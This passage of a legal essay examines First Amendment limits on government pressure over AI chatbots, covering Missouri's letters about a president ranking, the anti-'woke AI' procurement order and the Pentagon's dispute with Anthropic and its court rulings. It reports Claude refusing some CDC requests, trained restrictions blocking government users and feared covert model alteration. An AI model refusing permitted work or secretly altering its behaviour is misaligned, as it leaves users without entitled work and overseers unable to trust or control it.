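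In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the messages were speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question in the case.

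The best argument for protection is that people decide how a chatbot should behave. A company may write a policy that its model should not take sides on abortion and then train the model to follow it, much as an editor gives instructions to a staff writer. The argument against is that nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer or even knows what it will be. Protection is therefore easier to defend when an answer reflects a policy the company chose than when the company did not expect the answer.

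A company might not have to show that every answer is protected. As Lakier points out, the Court in *Bantam Books* did not sort Rhode Island's list into lawful and obscene titles before condemning the scheme. But that precedent would not help the company if a court decided that model outputs were not speech.

Officials may also want a chatbot to say more. Lakier found no court decision on whether pressure to publish speech is judged like pressure to remove it, but she argues that it should be, since the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. She expects such cases to be rare, because usually only the company would have standing to bring one. With a chatbot, the two kinds of demand are hard to separate. For example, if an official gets a company to move one president up in a ranking, another has to move down.

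### Andrew Bailey's letters about a ranking of presidents

On July 9, 2025, Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*. Missouri was then still suing federal officials in *Murthy*. Bailey complained about this request to chatbots: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism."

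The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* says that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's Gemini ranked Trump last. It also accuses Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but does not say what the answer was. Bailey thought the rankings ignored Trump's support for Israel, including his decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. According to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbots had cited other evidence, including that Trump had just used the antisemitic slur "shylock" in a speech and had dined with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, in 2022.

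Bailey's legal theory was consumer fraud. He argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral while training them to distort the facts, which might violate the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's consumer protection law. In the letters, he also raised the possible loss of a federal "safe harbor" for platforms that only host other people's content. He demanded an explanation of whether the companies treated political viewpoints differently, along with all internal records on how they selected, curated or censored inputs. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* noted that the request for documents could cover almost everything about how the companies train their models.

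The letters have a reasonable defense. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and a state attorney general is supposed to investigate it. If a company promised customers a politically neutral chatbot while secretly instructing it to disparage Republicans, Missouri could sue over the promise without regulating the chatbot's answers. The letters asked for information and did not expressly order anyone to change a ranking. Bailey said the companies' earnings from Missourians put the matter within his authority.

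But the defense requires a specific advertising claim that was false. In the letters, Bailey accuses the companies of claiming that their chatbots "simply ferret out facts" and present them without bias, which sounds more like his paraphrase than advertising copy. The ranking is also weak evidence of fraud, because which president was worst on antisemitism is a matter of opinion and a chatbot may answer differently the next time someone asks. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that the fraud theory was "performatively ridiculous."

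Lakier's reply was closer to the holding in *Vullo*. She said that Bailey's power to enforce consumer protection law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how chatbots speak about Trump. Vullo also had a law to enforce, and some of the insurers had broken it.

Most of the four guideposts count against Bailey. He had direct power to investigate the companies, and he told them they might have broken the law. His announcement called the chatbots' answers "propaganda" and promised to "aggressively push back" against "censorship targeted at our President." The evidence is weakest on how the companies took the letters, because they said almost nothing in public. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply.

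Bailey's choice of targets also suggests that he cared more about Trump than about antisemitism or consumers. That same week, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was calling itself "MechaHitler." Platformer noted that Bailey had not sent xAI a letter.

The evidence as a whole points to coercion. If the threat was meant to change the rankings, a court that treated them as protected speech would probably find the letters unlawful. That protection would be easier to establish if, as Bailey suspected, the companies deliberately trained their chatbots to rank Trump last, because the rankings would then express the companies' political opinion, which the First Amendment protects strongly. If the rankings were an accident of training, it would be harder to treat them as the companies' speech, but there would be less reason to suspect fraud.

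It is less certain that the companies could have gone to court right away. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit lifted an injunction that Google had won against Mississippi's attorney general, partly because Google faced no penalty yet for ignoring his subpoena. But in 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an injunction against the Texas attorney general's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, holding that the group was likely to prove the investigation was retaliation for protected speech.

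None of the four companies seems to have sued, and Missouri does not seem to have sued over the rankings. Bailey left that September for a senior post at the FBI. Douek warned that officials who send such letters often aren't trying to win in court, because the documents they demand may contain remarks about conservatives that they can use to embarrass a company. She also said the legal rule matters little if companies prefer to appease the officials. Nothing public shows whether any of the four quietly changed its chatbot's answers.

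### Jim Jordan's letters about the Biden administration

On March 13, 2025, four months before Bailey's letters, Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration going back to 2020, to find out whether it had "coerced or colluded" with them to censor lawful speech in AI products. The letters were requests with a two-week deadline, although Platformer and others described them as subpoenas. A company may refuse a request, but Jordan's committee could then issue a subpoena, which the company would have a legal duty to obey.

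Jordan suspected that officials had made companies restrict their models too much, while Bailey thought the companies had not restricted them enough.

The inquiry has produced little public evidence about chatbots. In September 2025, Google's parent company told Jordan that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed it over COVID-19 content, but this concerned users' YouTube videos. No published reply to the March letters seems to show an official demanding that a company change a model's answers. Officials may still have made such demands, since the companies may have replied in private.

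An inquiry into government pressure can itself put pressure on companies. An AI company that has to hand over its emails about reducing bias may decide that the work is not worth the trouble. Jordan could also call executives to a hearing. In a 2023 case over Senator Elizabeth Warren's criticism of Amazon for promoting a book about COVID-19, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a single senator could not use the government's power against the company. Lakier thinks that *Vullo* undermines this reasoning, and she names committee chairs as lawmakers who can make credible threats.

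Even so, Jordan's letters were much less coercive than Bailey's. In them, he asked about the companies' past dealings with the government and did not object to any particular chatbot answer or accuse the companies of breaking a law. Congress may also properly investigate whether officials have censored people. A lawsuit against Jordan would have to overcome the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause as well, which protects members of Congress from being sued over legitimate legislative work.

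### The FTC instruction and the NSA's request

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws used an idea similar to Bailey's, that changing a chatbot's answers can deceive consumers. It gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, ninety days to issue a policy statement explaining when that ban overrides state laws that require companies to alter their models' "truthful outputs." The order said a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems might force models to give false results.

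The order is a public, formal act aimed at state laws, so it is not the kind of jawboning Bailey practiced. It could still influence companies, because one that adjusted its model to comply with Colorado's law might worry that the FTC would call the adjustment deceptive. But a policy statement only sets out the agency's reading of the law, and a court would have to agree with that reading before a state law was preempted. It is also unclear who would decide which outputs are truthful. Truthfulness may be easy to judge for a date or a sum, but it is much harder to judge for a ranking of presidents.

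A more ambiguous case in 2026 involved the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government that their unreleased models were finding weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked AI companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the results.

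Anthropic's joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) did not mention the request or announce a pause. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests they disagreed with a pause.

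Nothing in these accounts amounts to a threat. An agency that asks a company to hold back dangerous findings, and gives a serious reason, is using persuasion. But VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several of them. A company waiting for approval of its next model might find even a friendly request hard to refuse. If an official had linked that approval to the request, it would look much more like Vullo's alleged offer to the insurer.

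A pause would also affect more than speech. Publishing a mathematical result is speech, but running a model to search for weaknesses in encryption is harder to call speech, so the First Amendment might protect the paper but not the research behind it.

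## When the government is the AI company's customer

An agency that buys a chatbot has to decide what it wants, so it needs more freedom than an official who presses a company over products sold to other people. If the Department of Energy wants a model that avoids politics, it can put that in the contract and reject any product that doesn't comply. But some federal contracts are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and officials can use the threat of losing one to influence what a company does outside the contract.

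The rule against unconstitutional conditions limits this pressure. The government may not make a contract or another benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if nobody was entitled to the benefit. The leading case on contractors is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation, meaning government punishment for their own protected speech. Contractors get somewhat less protection than other citizens, because courts weigh their speech against the government's interest in running its services well.

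The rule also covers attempts to control what a company will say in the future. In 2013, the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but not use that money to control what the groups said outside the program.

### The order against "woke AI"

In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 23, 2025, President Trump told agencies to buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that follow two principles:

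- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI," meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

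One of Trump's examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images.

The order applies to models bought by executive and military departments, independent agencies and government-owned corporations. It does not regulate what a company sells to anyone else, and Trump wrote in it that the government should be reluctant to regulate how privately sold models work. Each contract must require the model to comply with the two principles. If a vendor breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

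In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the president's budget director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies how to carry this out. His guidance of December 11 exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source license, and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. Agencies must put the requirements in new contracts and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before any extension. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter about the new requirements on May 8. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

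Vendors must provide at least their acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, user guides and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency may also ask for the system prompt, the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would include a state law such as Colorado's. But Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He also told them to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, though a single slanted answer would not be enough.

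The order's defenders can say that the government is only setting requirements for its own tools. An agency that uses a model to summarize medical research has good reason to want accurate summaries, and a federal employee should not have to work around political bias in a model. A vendor can also satisfy the neutrality principle in part by disclosing the judgments built into its model, for instance by showing the agency the system prompt.

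Lakier and Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, object that companies will change the model everyone uses. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts might train one model to suit the administration and sell it to the public too. Trump would have welcomed that, since he encouraged all American companies to "join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" when he signed the order, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

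The neutrality principle is also less neutral than it sounds, because DEI is the only ideology it names. Trump's definition of DEI includes building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which some researchers consider factual subjects. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that President Biden's AI order took the opposite view of bias, warning that AI could worsen discrimination. Companies that adjust their models to suit one president may therefore have to adjust them again for the next.

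There seems to be no public evidence that any company changed its general model because of the order. Such a change would be hard to detect, but companies have cheaper ways to comply, such as giving federal users a different system prompt or selling the government a separate version, as Anthropic was already doing. For now, the objection is a plausible prediction.

The order is probably lawful as long as agencies apply it only to the models they buy. The government's position would be much weaker if an agency rejected a suitable model because of what the company's public chatbot said about the president.

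### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The dispute with Anthropic began over a different contract term. This account relies mainly on Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose title is now secretary of war, ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include similar language.

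Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. Amodei also discussed the dangers of both uses in a long essay and a newspaper interview. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

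On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. That label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

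The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this barred a company making boots for the Army from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails.

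Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment behind it, said in an email to Anthropic about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws and challenges under one of them must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

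### The California ruling on retaliation

Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. It had engaged in protected speech.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial reason for the response.

If it did, the government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

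The government argued that the case was a contract dispute involving no speech. Lin relied on *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about pressure on insurers' business relationships. She held that Amodei's statements about military AI were protected even though they concerned a contract under negotiation, because the limits on such technology are a matter of public concern.

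The government did not dispute the second point. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns.

The officials' own words were the best evidence on the third point. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael wrote in his risk assessment that the danger had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

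Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. But she held that the government had acted as a regulator and not just as a customer, so it could not claim the extra freedom *Umbehr* gives it in dealing with contractors. Hegseth had told private companies whom they could deal with on work that had nothing to do with the military, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this. Lin added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test for contractors, because the measures went far beyond any security risk the government had identified.

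The ban put contractors in the position of the insurers in *Vullo*, since they risked losing Pentagon work if they kept dealing with Anthropic.

### The government's case

The government argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might withhold its product during a war. Michael said Anthropic told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to either of the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC. Because nobody can fully inspect how a model works, the government feared that Anthropic might alter a future version in ways that testing would miss.

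On this account, Anthropic's refusal to sign had destroyed the Pentagon's trust, and the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished. Officials also kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, which would be strange if those statements had angered them.

Thayer (2026) defends much of this reasoning in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses."

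Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a high security clearance. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and the company had worked to resolve the CDC's problem. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, but by that reasoning, signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

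The ultimatum is the government's best evidence. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term, and Anthropic could apparently have avoided punishment by signing. This suggests the refusal mattered more than Lin allowed. But it doesn't explain why Michael counted press statements as part of the risk, or why agencies with no role in national security had to stop using Claude. If Anthropic had refused quietly, it might well have lost its Pentagon work, but a ban on its dealings with other companies would have been much less likely.

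### The ruling in Washington

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

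The law in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that an American company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, and that wording is easier to apply to a company that builds restrictions into its own model.

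The courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, which the difference in wording does not explain. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin had relied mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) had described the company's claim in April as one of punishment for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its views, which covers both the criticism Lin focused on and the refusal Katsas focused on.

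Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Henderson had criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box." That description would apply to every large language model the Pentagon buys.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words indicated what threats it meant. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

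The majority's view is easiest to defend for the Pentagon's own systems, because a customer can reasonably insist on a tool that follows its instructions. The ruling did not approve Hegseth's wider ban on contractors or Trump's order to all agencies.

| Measure | What it did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin held that it was retaliation |
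| Hegseth's ban, February 27 | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin held it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under the older law, March 3 | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems | Lin held it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 law, early March | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for the Pentagon | The appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 |

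Anthropic asked all of the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case on October 13. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

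In California, Lin decided that Anthropic should get a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by a week. The government had already appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

### What carries over from *Murthy*

Officials named Anthropic, punished it directly and explained why in public, so the company did not have the problem that defeated Hines. It could also show that the threat was continuing, because the government still defended the measures and refused to agree to an injunction against them.

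Other people affected by the measures would find it harder to sue. Suppose an engineer at a defense contractor lost access to Claude after Hegseth's announcement. She would have to show that her employer dropped Claude because of the ban, not because of price or performance, and would probably restore it if a court lifted the ban. An email from her employer citing Hegseth's post would help her as much as the officials' boasts helped Rosado.

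*Murthy* is less helpful on whether Anthropic's restrictions are themselves speech. Lin found that what the company said about its two restrictions and its reasons for them was protected speech. She did not decide whether limiting how customers may use a model is also protected, or rule on Anthropic's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination by the government. An AI company that rejected the same contract term without publicly explaining why would therefore have a weaker retaliation claim, even if its punishment were just as severe.
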